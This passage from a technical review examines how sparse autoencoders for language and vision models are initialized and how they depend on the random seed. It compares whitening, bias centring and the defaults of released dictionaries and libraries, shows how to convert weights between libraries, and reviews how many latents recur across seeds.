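Active Subspace Initialization avoids this drawback because it changes the starting weights, not the data. On Evo1 it did not help at its usual setting of 768 directions. Those directions still include the few dominant ones, so latents aligned with them still activate in place of the others. The death rate was low only with one or two directions, which made all 8,192 latents start on a line or in a plane and so defeated the purpose of a large dictionary. According to a heading in the paper's appendix, the method fixes the remaining cases, but the results under it show that it doesn't. Wang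 and colleagues' attention outputs have many directions of comparable strength, so the Evo1 result is not evidence against using the method on them.

#### Does whitening improve the latents?

Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) tested whitening for a different purpose in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*. They trained ReLU and TopK autoencoders with 16,384 or 65,536 latents on middle layers of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, and scored them on SAEBench. The table shows averages over all their settings.

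| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Probing accuracy, best single latent | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removing spurious correlations | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Targeted removal of one concept | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

The improvement in single-latent probing appears with both activation functions and is fairly convincing. The paper's most striking result is a 372% gain in targeted removal for ReLU, but the score rises only from 0.021 to 0.098, which is still below ordinary TopK. The last two measures did not change significantly for TopK. The ReLU comparison also fixes the penalty coefficient rather than L0, and the same coefficient can produce a different L0 after whitening rescales the activations.

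Simon and colleagues cite these results as evidence that weighting all directions equally in the loss improves the latents. But Sarawatula and Klindt undo the whitening before computing the reconstruction error, so high-variance directions still count for more in the loss. Their whitening also subtracts the mean, and they don't test centering alone, so the gain in probing could come partly from centering.

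#### A dominant direction in language models

Simon and colleagues' paper appears to have no direct reply or replication yet. The closest later work, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026), found that a single principal component accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in middle layers of ten language models, even after subtracting the mean. The cause is massive activations, which are enormous values that occur on a few tokens, often the first in the text.

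Simon and colleagues report a healthy effective rank for GPT-2, which seems to contradict this, but they normalize each token first and so remove most of the influence of a few tokens with very large activations. Leaving out the first token of each text lowered the component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

Delisle and Tan compare whitening with a narrower remedy, which removes the dominant component from the input and adds it back after decoding. All their autoencoders train on centered data, so the comparison separates the effect of whitening from that of centering. In the table, the removal method uses 63 latents plus one number for the removed component, which matches the total of 64 for the other methods. Both error columns give the share of variance left unexplained.

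| Model | Method | Total error | Error outside the dominant component | Language-model loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Centering only | 0.0043 | 0.137 | 4.114 |
| GPT-2 | Removal | 0.0043 | 0.134 | 4.116 |
| GPT-2 | Whitening | 0.0049 | 0.134 | 4.136 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Centering only | 0.0004 | 0.323 | 2.505 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Removal | 0.0002 | 0.202 | 2.465 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Whitening | 0.0010 | 0.196 | 2.465 |

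On Qwen, centering alone leaves almost a third of the variance outside the dominant component unexplained. Whitening the activations or removing the dominant component cuts that error by more than a third. On GPT-2, neither helps much, and whitening slightly worsens the language model's predictions. Results for Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B are closer to GPT-2's. Whitening a language model's activations therefore looks worthwhile mainly when one direction dominates as completely as it does in Qwen, and removing that direction works about as well without raising the total error.

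## Settings used in released dictionaries and training libraries

None of the public dictionaries and training libraries below whitens activations by default, and only OpenMOSS's library recommends initializing the biases from data. The others start with random directions and a decoder bias of zero.

Gemma Scope's main release has more than 400 autoencoders covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extends the collection to Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The paper is dated 16 September 2025, and Google DeepMind (2025) announced the release on 19 December. SAELens, an open-source library for training and loading sparse autoencoders, changed its defaults in version 6. OpenMOSS's documentation is undated, so its row gives the recommended settings.

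| Release or version | Decoder start | Encoder start | Starting column length | Decoder bias | Encoder bias | Input centred at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope autoencoders (August 2024) | Random | Decoder's transpose | 1 | Zero, shared | Zero | No |
| Gemma Scope transcoders (August 2024) | Random | Not the transpose | 1 | Zero, output only | Zero | No |
| Gemma Scope 2, single-layer autoencoders (2025) | Random | Decoder's transpose | 1 | Zero, shared | Zero | No |
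| SAELens v6 (2025) | Random | Decoder's transpose | Anthropic's April 2024 heuristic | Zero, shared in the tutorial | Not stated | No |
| OpenMOSS, recommended (undated) | Random, optionally within the active subspace | Not stated | Chosen by grid search | Geometric median | From mean pre-activations | Yes, through the encoder bias |

Initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder is close to standard for autoencoders. Lieberum and colleagues cite Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2024 recipes, and SAELens follows Anthropic's, so their agreement is not independent evidence for this initialization. OpenAI's 2024 test is still the main experiment supporting it. Lieberum and colleagues drop both the transpose initialization and the pre-encoder bias subtraction for transcoders, because a transcoder's input and output spaces differ.

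Released dictionaries and training libraries differ in how they set the biases and the initial length of the weight vectors. Gemma Scope's shared bias starts at zero, so it subtracts nothing from the inputs on the first step, and the inputs are centred only to the extent that training moves the bias to their mean.

### What SAELens changed in version 6

SAELens used to let users choose how to initialize the decoder bias. An earlier SAELens tutorial set it to zero, mentioned the geometric median as an alternative, and did not subtract the bias from the input. Version 6 removed this choice, along with the options for initializing the decoder weights, and the decoder bias now always starts at zero. The maintainers say they removed the options because having so many confused and daunted new users, while training practice had changed quickly. They cite no experiment that favours zero.

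The SAELens version 6 tutorial, *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, subtracts the decoder bias from the input. The maintainers explain this choice only for matching pursuit, an architecture that picks latents one at a time, for which they think centring the inputs is a good idea.

Version 6 was also meant to let people train on any kind of model, including vision models. Simon and colleagues found that vision models are among those where a centred start matters most, so the geometric-median option was removed just as it became more useful. Users can still subtract the median from the data or set the decoder bias to the median before training. If the library rescales activations, the bias has to be the median of the rescaled activations. If the library doesn't subtract the decoder bias from the input, the encoder bias also has to start at −W_enc m, where m is the median.

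The starting length of the decoder columns is less clear. A draft of the change in *Refactor arch configs* (chanind, 2025) described columns of length 1, but the migration guide refers to Anthropic's heuristic, for which Anthropic considered 0.1 reasonable in most cases. Length matters more for ReLU autoencoders, so it is worth printing the column lengths before training one.

Version 6 also raised the starting JumpReLU threshold from 0.001 to 0.01 and widened the window for its approximate gradient from 0.001 to 0.05. The stated purpose of the wider window is to make the autoencoders more responsive during training. A wider window lets more inputs move each threshold.

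SAELens's tutorial also has an example meant to match Anthropic's 2025 JumpReLU setup. It uses the same threshold of 0.1, wide gradient window and pre-activation loss, but does not set the encoder biases by firing rate.

### OpenMOSS's three options

In OpenMOSS's library, a newly created autoencoder contains only empty tensors, which a separate initializer has to fill. OpenMOSS recommends three options for that initializer.

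The first sets the decoder bias to the geometric median of the activations instead of zero. OpenMOSS's autoencoders have separate biases, so this centres the reconstruction but not the encoder's input.

The second option sets each latent's encoder bias from its mean pre-activation. OpenMOSS describes this as starting the bias "with the mean", but centring requires the negative of the mean, since adding the mean would double the offset.

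The two options also use different centres. The encoder starts centred on the mean, because a latent's mean pre-activation is w_i·μ, while the decoder starts at the geometric median. This hardly matters on most models. But on the four where Simon and colleagues found that centring on the mean leaves many latents dead, OpenMOSS's encoder would start with the same problem, and a better decoder bias would not help. OpenMOSS describes the option as robust to skewed activations, but that doesn't hold in such cases. Starting the encoder bias at −W_enc m would solve this.

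The third option, a grid search, tries different lengths for the encoder and decoder weights and keeps the one with the lowest initial reconstruction error. Suppose the encoder starts as the decoder's transpose, every column has length s, and the biases remove the centre. Let x be the centred input and y its reconstruction at s = 1. With TopK, or with ReLU, changing the length turns the reconstruction into s²y. The average squared error is then smallest when

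s² = average of x·y / average of ‖y‖²

OpenMOSS's example has 768 dimensions, eight latents per dimension and k = 64. For activations with no preferred direction, the best length is about 0.8, which lowers the initial normalized error to a little over 0.6, from about 0.75 at length 1. With ReLU, the best length would be about 0.45, and a length of 1 would make the first reconstruction about four times too long. The search therefore helps modestly with TopK and much more with ReLU.

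OpenMOSS gives no measurements for any of the three options. Wang and colleagues, from the same group, used neither bias option in their published tests of Active Subspace Initialization.

The repository for OpenMOSS's *Language Model SAEs* library includes a schedule that starts with a large k and lowers it during training. Wang and colleagues found that the benefit of a subspace start disappeared under such a schedule, so there is little reason to combine the two. The repository also has a script for reproducing Llama Scope, which OpenMOSS released in October 2024. But OpenMOSS warns that the repository's examples are outdated, so the script is a poor guide to current settings.

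### Starting from dictionaries that are already trained

Gemma Scope 2 also includes crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders, which predict the outputs of several MLP layers from their inputs. These take a lot of compute to train, so McDougall and colleagues initialize them from dictionaries already trained on single layers.

Simply joining the single-layer dictionaries produced redundant latents, because different layers had latents for nearly the same concept. McDougall and colleagues therefore work through the layers from the earliest onwards, choosing the first latents in each dictionary. Their training method, Matryoshka, tends to put more general latents first. Whenever they choose a latent, they rule out the most similar latents in later layers. They measure similarity by the dot product between the earlier latent's decoder column and the later latent's encoder row.

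The joined model has more active latents than desired, so training starts with a high L0 target, which is lowered over 50,000 steps. Each layer is also rescaled separately, which makes training more stable.

McDougall and colleagues found that the decoder columns in the crosscoder they tracked stayed fairly close to their starting directions on average. They interpret this as a sign that the single-layer latents are good approximations to what the crosscoder needs, but it could also mean that training tends to stay near any decent start. They report shorter training time, not better final quality.

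The dictionaries for instruction-tuned models similarly start from the trained dictionaries for the corresponding base models. This speeds up convergence and makes the two versions easier to compare.

### Why rescaling does not replace centring

Gemma Scope's pipeline divides every activation vector by one constant C, which makes the average squared length 1. SAELens's tutorial rescales activations to an average length of √d, following Anthropic's convention. Neither method changes the mean-to-spread ratio γ, so as many latents start dead as without rescaling.

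With an average squared length of 1, the mean and the spread satisfy ‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖² = 1, which gives

‖σ‖² = 1/(1 + γ²)

Variation between inputs makes up half of the squared length at γ = 1 but only 0.4% at γ = 15. A fixed sparsity coefficient therefore penalizes each active latent about 113 times as heavily at γ = 15 as at γ = 1, relative to the variation the latent could explain. Lieberum and colleagues rescale activations so that one coefficient works across layers, but the coefficient transfers well only if those layers have a similar γ. Subtracting the mean before rescaling would avoid the problem, because the spread would then be 1 in every layer.

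Rescaling reduces how far a bias initialized at zero has to move. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so the entries of the rescaled mean have a root mean square of at most 0.02. At Gemma Scope's learning rate of 0.00007, Adam can move a bias entry that far in about 300 steps, and the shortest runs last roughly a million. But the encoder and decoder entries are just as small, so latents may learn to reconstruct the mean equally fast.

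A few very long activation vectors can distort the scale. If one token in 1,024 has a vector 500 times as long as the others, setting the average squared length to 1 leaves the ordinary vectors with a length of 0.06, while setting the average length to 1 leaves them at 0.67. Lieberum and colleagues exclude the tokens that mark the start and end of a text, which removes a common source of such vectors. Users of Gemma Scope should exclude these tokens too, because the autoencoders were not trained on them.

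JumpReLU settings also depend on the scale. If the encoder rows have the same length, a threshold of 0.001 at Gemma Scope's scale corresponds to about 0.048 at Anthropic's scale for Gemma 2 2B. Copying 0.001 unchanged makes the threshold and its gradient window 48 times too small relative to the activations. This may partly explain why SAELens's old defaults were unresponsive.

### Moving weights between libraries

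Suppose someone trains a dictionary with a shared bias b and loads it into code that does not subtract b from the input. Latent i's pre-activation is then wrong by w_i·b. By the equivalence between the two forms, the encoder bias has to become b_enc − W_enc b, while the decoder bias stays as it is. If training also divided the activations by C, the full conversion, which Lieberum and colleagues give for Gemma Scope, is

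b_enc′ = C b_enc − C W_enc b

b_dec′ = C b

θ′ = C θ

The weight matrices do not change. Each latent's activation becomes C times as large, so activation strengths cannot be compared directly with those from training.

One example is a latent with w = v = (0.6, 0.8), b = (0.5, 0), b_enc = −0.1, θ = 0.2 and C = 10. The raw activation vector is (10, 5), and the correct new encoder bias is −4.

| How the weights are loaded | Latent's activation | Reconstruction | Squared error |
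|---|---|---|---|
| Correct conversion | 6 | (8.6, 4.8) | 2.0 |
| Missing the −C W_enc b term | 9 | (10.4, 7.2) | 5.0 |
| Correct conversion, but the code subtracts b_dec′ again | 3 | (6.8, 2.4) | 17.0 |
| Original weights and biases, with C ignored | 9.6 | (6.3, 7.7) | 21.2 |

Forgetting to rescale the threshold makes no difference on this input. On (7, 2), however, the latent would fire at 1.8 even though the correct threshold is 2.

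None of these mistakes causes an error message, because all the shapes match. For instance, the code for AI Safety Foundation's *Tied Biases (Pre-Encoder and Post-Decoder)* uses one parameter for both the subtraction and the addition, and a decoder bias that is only added has the same shape. In SAELens, the setting to check is `apply_b_dec_to_input`. A good test is to run some activations through the loaded dictionary and compare L0 and reconstruction error with the published values. For a TopK dictionary, only reconstruction error is informative, since L0 stays at k even when the wrong latents are selected.

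Rescaling decoder columns to unit length can change which latents TopK selects, though it is harmless under ReLU and JumpReLU. Dividing a column by its length requires multiplying the latent's encoder row, encoder bias and threshold by that length, which also rescales its pre-activation. For example, two latents with pre-activations of 3 and 2 and column lengths of 0.5 and 1 would have pre-activations of 1.5 and 2 after rescaling, which reverses their order.

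SAELens (2025) fixed the conversion of its old TopK autoencoders in version 6.12.3, released on 26 September 2025, so anyone who loaded one with an earlier release of version 6 should load it again. SAELens also saves BatchTopK autoencoders as JumpReLU ones, so their thresholds need rescaling too.

Gemma Scope's transcoders take their input with nothing subtracted. Their decoder bias applies to the MLP layer's output, but it has the same number of entries as the input, so code that subtracts it from the input by mistake will still run without an error. The transcoders also require a version of Gemma in which the scaling weights of the normalization step before each MLP layer have been folded into the MLP's weights. Lieberum and colleagues provide code for loading the model this way.

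A decoder that seems to be missing from a released autoencoder may only be missing from its printed summary. In *SAE Incorrect Fields*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, dhruvbpai reported that the printed summary of an autoencoder with 262,144 latents showed only the encoder. The decoder was stored separately as `W_dec`, so a conversion script that copies only the listed layers would leave it out.

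## How far the random start decides which latents are learned

Two autoencoders that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes every random draw in a training run, can learn different dictionaries. This can happen even when they have the same L0 and reconstruction error and equally few dead latents. A researcher who has named the latents of one autoencoder may find many of them missing from the other.

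### Matching latents across runs

Latents have no natural order, so latent 7 in one run may correspond to latent 20,000 in another. To compare two runs, researchers usually compute the cosine similarity between every decoder column in run A and every column in run B, then use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

Suppose each run has three latents in a plane. Run A's columns point at 0, 30 and 90 degrees, and run B's at 20, 60 and 150 degrees. These are the cosines:

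| | B1 (20°) | B2 (60°) | B3 (150°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (0°) | 0.94 | 0.50 | −0.87 |
| A2 (30°) | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.50 |
| A3 (90°) | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

The best pairing is A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total similarity of 2.31. It leaves out the most similar pair, A2 and B1, because using that pair would leave A1 without a good match. At a threshold of 0.7, two of the three latents have a match. Taking each latent's nearest neighbour instead would give three out of three, because B1 would count for both A1 and A2. On real dictionaries the two methods give almost the same result.

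A stricter rule also matches the encoder rows separately, and counts a latent as shared only if both matchings choose the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. If the encoder rows of A2 and B2 had a cosine of 0.6, only one latent in the example would be shared. A cosine of 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees, is far higher than chance would produce. Among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest to a given direction has a cosine of only about 0.15 with it.

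Dead latents limit the overlap between two runs with different seeds, because their random starting weights match nothing in the other run. If 30% of latents are dead from the start, at most 70% can be shared.

### How much two seeds have in common

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, applied the strict rule to two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents each. They trained both on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so the runs differed only in their starting weights. The two autoencoders shared 42% of their latents. For autoencoders with about 131,000 latents trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

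They then trained seven more autoencoders on the Pythia layer. On average, about 35% of a run's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight runs. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of recurring in each run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. So some latents must recur in almost every run, while others almost never do.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found the same split with 96 seeds, using TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents trained on GPT-2's residual stream. A latent reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average, and relatively few latents had rates near the middle of the range. The average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the matching rule compared only decoder columns, which made it easier to meet. The dictionaries were also half the size.

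In Paulo and Belrose's own tests, overlap between seeds also fell as they added latents or raised k, and it rose with longer training. ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones, even at similar sparsity. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had reported that training was robust to a change of seed, and its use of ReLU and smaller dictionaries helps explain why.

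Chen and colleagues also found TopK the least consistent method in their comparison on Qwen2.5-1.5B, possibly because TopK gives the same loss to any two dictionaries that reach the same error with k latents. An L1 penalty also distinguishes between such dictionaries by their total activation, so fewer of them have the same loss.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that autoencoders trained from different random starts seem to diverge more as they get larger, but some of that divergence could come from too little training. At a fixed k, adding latents makes each one fire less often, so a larger autoencoder may need more data before its latents settle.

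*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) shows that latents settle slowly. It compares autoencoders trained on small samples with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens of Gemma-2-2B activations. The table gives the share of latents that meet the strict rule.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
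| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens, so a flat error curve does not mean the dictionary has stopped changing. Ghosh and colleagues used the same number of training steps at every data budget, so they attribute the rise in overlap to the extra data rather than longer training.

These runs almost certainly started from the same random weights as their reference. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507). With independent starts and at least 16,384 latents, the chance of a given pair sharing an index would be about one in 16,000 or less. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about the effect of changing the seed, which would probably lower them.

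### Building the decoder from data points

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reduces seed dependence by restricting the decoder columns. It groups a vision model's activations into 32,000 clusters and requires every column to be a weighted average of the cluster centres, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. For example, centres at (4, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2) with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give the column (2.5, 1). The relaxed version adds a small free correction to each column.

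Anthropic's 2025 method uses data points only to set the starting weights, whereas this restriction applies throughout training. Fel and colleagues measure stability as the average cosine similarity between matched decoder columns across four runs. These are their results on the vision model DINOv2, with 2,000 latents. Convex NMF is an older method of factorizing a data matrix.

| Method | Variance explained | Average matched cosine |
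|---|---|---|
| TopK | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| ReLU | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal | 89.3% | 0.93 |

The relaxed archetypal autoencoder is far more stable than TopK and reconstructs almost as well. On synthetic collages of known objects, its best latent for each object averaged 94% accuracy at detecting that object, against 81% for TopK. This accuracy matters because stability alone is easy to get, as convex NMF shows.

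The cause of the stability is less certain. In the published pseudocode, each decoder column starts exactly at one cluster centre, so runs that use the same centres start with the same decoder, whatever their seed. Training an ordinary TopK autoencoder from those centres without the restriction would separate the effect of the shared start from that of the restriction.

The archetypal columns also resemble one another more than the TopK columns do, which makes a close match easier to find. One direction accounts for about 17% of their total squared length, compared with 0.7% for TopK, based on the stable ranks that Fel and colleagues report.

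### A transpose start with a weight penalty

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, penalize the squared size of the weights. They first tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, with 1,568 latents and three seeds. They call a latent alive if its encoder row and decoder column have a cosine above 0.1, whereas the usual definition is based on whether the latent fires.

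| Starting weights and decoder | Weight penalty | Decoder match above 0.7 | Strictly shared, all | Strictly shared, alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, free lengths | None | 3.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Transpose, columns of length 1 | None | 48.3% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Independent, free lengths | Squared | 7.4% | 4.9% | 2.9% |
| Transpose, columns of length 1 | Squared | 42.9% | 12.5% | 22.5% |

Without the penalty, the transpose start and fixed column lengths together gave many more decoder matches between seeds, but the encoder rows still differed. Adding the penalty raised the strict overlap from 1.7% to 12.5% of all latents. The effect of the transpose start alone is unknown because every run that used it also fixed the column lengths.

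The penalty also affects a latent that never fires, because it adds a gradient of 2λw to each weight w, where λ is the penalty's coefficient. The latent's encoder row then shrinks towards zero, gradually erasing its random start.

On Pythia-70M, Jedryszek and Crook kept the transpose start in every run and varied only the penalty. The strictly shared fraction of alive latents rose from under 2% to about 35%. But at k = 40, only 1,699 of 16,384 latents were alive with the penalty, so about 35% of them is roughly 600 latents, while 2% of 16,384 is roughly 330. If the baseline was close to 2%, the number of shared latents less than doubled.

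Small dictionaries overlap more even without the penalty. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the penalty finding a suitable dictionary size, and they leave the comparison with a smaller, unpenalized autoencoder to future work. Losing 90% of the latents is hard to justify if a small dictionary would do as well.

They also report that steering, which adds a decoder column to the model's activations to change its output, succeeded 13.0% of the time with the penalty and 6.3% without it. These rates count only latents with a valid explanation, and 115 of the 300 penalized latents they sampled had none. Counting those as failures lowers the 13.0% to 8.0%.

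### Starting from a trained dictionary

A trained dictionary can replace the random start. *Group-SAE* (2024), a paper on training autoencoders for groups of layers, reports that Ghilardi and colleagues showed earlier that year that autoencoder weights transfer between layers of the same model, in both directions. Other teams have transferred autoencoder weights from base models to their instruction-tuned versions, and the old latents can largely persist, as they did in the Gemma Scope 2 crosscoder.

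Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much it matters which latents from earlier runs are used to build a new dictionary. They pooled the decoder columns from several runs, removed near-duplicates and estimated how often each remaining latent recurred across seeds. They then built new dictionaries of 16,384 latents from the most recurrent latents, the least recurrent ones or a random selection, and trained each briefly.

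The dictionaries built from recurrent latents came close to the explained variance of an ordinary autoencoder. Those built from the least recurrent latents remained much worse, so brief training did not undo a poor start. However, training moved some of the recurrent latents away from their starting directions and towards ones that recur less often, which suggests that the less recurrent directions help reconstruction. The method saves computation overall only if the earlier runs already exist.

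Agreement between two dictionaries is harder to interpret when they start from the same weights, since they may agree partly because neither moved far from those weights during training. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. They think this probably contributed to another group's success in matching latents between adjacent layers.

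### Two readings of seed dependence

Paulo and Belrose take their results as evidence that autoencoders do not recover a unique list of the model's own units. On this view, a dictionary is one useful way of dividing up activation space, and training with a different seed produces a different division.

Alternatively, a model may represent far more features than a dictionary can hold, so each run learns a different sample. Some unmatched latents fit this account well. One in the Pythia experiment fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. The closest latent in the other run had a cosine similarity of about 0.10 to it and fired on word fragments.

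A simple sampling model can reproduce both the 42% and the 35% from the Pythia runs. In this model, about 37% of each dictionary's latents appear in every run, and each of the others has a 7% chance of appearing in any given run. Each dictionary would then draw its other 20,000 or so latents from a pool of about 290,000. But under this model, every latent would eventually recur if researchers trained enough autoencoders. The trend Paulo and Belrose found over nine seeds fits better with some latents never recurring.

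Larger dictionaries overlapped less, which also counts against the sampling view, because larger samples from a fixed pool should overlap more. Defenders of the view can reply that larger dictionaries learn rarer features, which are more numerous and get less training.

Gerasimov and colleagues' results suggest that the latents that rarely recur across seeds still span much the same subspace each time. Different sets of latents can do this because a subspace can be described by many sets of axes. In a 20-dimensional subspace, for instance, two random sets of 20 perpendicular axes span exactly the same space, yet the closest axis in the second set to a given axis in the first has a cosine of only about 0.4 with it. If the data doesn't favour one set of axes, the seed determines which set the autoencoder learns.

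The rarely recurring latents also matter less to the model. Removing them did less damage than removing a quarter as many recurrent ones, a ratio chosen to account for how often each kind fires. So the first reading seems right for many of the unstable latents, while the recurrent ones are better candidates for the model's own units. But recurrence doesn't prove that a latent is one of those units, because absorption and hedging follow from the training loss and could produce the same wrong latent under every seed.

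Two dictionaries that reconstruct equally well are not necessarily equally good accounts of a model. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of neural networks that solve physics equations, describes dictionaries with an average matched cosine of about 0.35 as different but equally valid decompositions. A more direct test is to remove a latent in one run and its match in the other, then compare the effects on the model's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting this kind of test alongside cosine similarity. On DINOv2, the share of matched pairs that passed the test rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

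How much a better start could help depends on why the runs disagree. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, with enough data, two runs learn the same latents if training reaches the lowest possible loss and only one dictionary achieves it, ignoring the order of the latents. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to a failure of the first condition, since training can stop in many different local minima. If so, a better start might lead to a better dictionary. The reproducible subspaces suggest instead that the second condition fails because several dictionaries are about equally good. In that case, a fixed seed or a shared set of data points would make the result repeatable but no more accurate.
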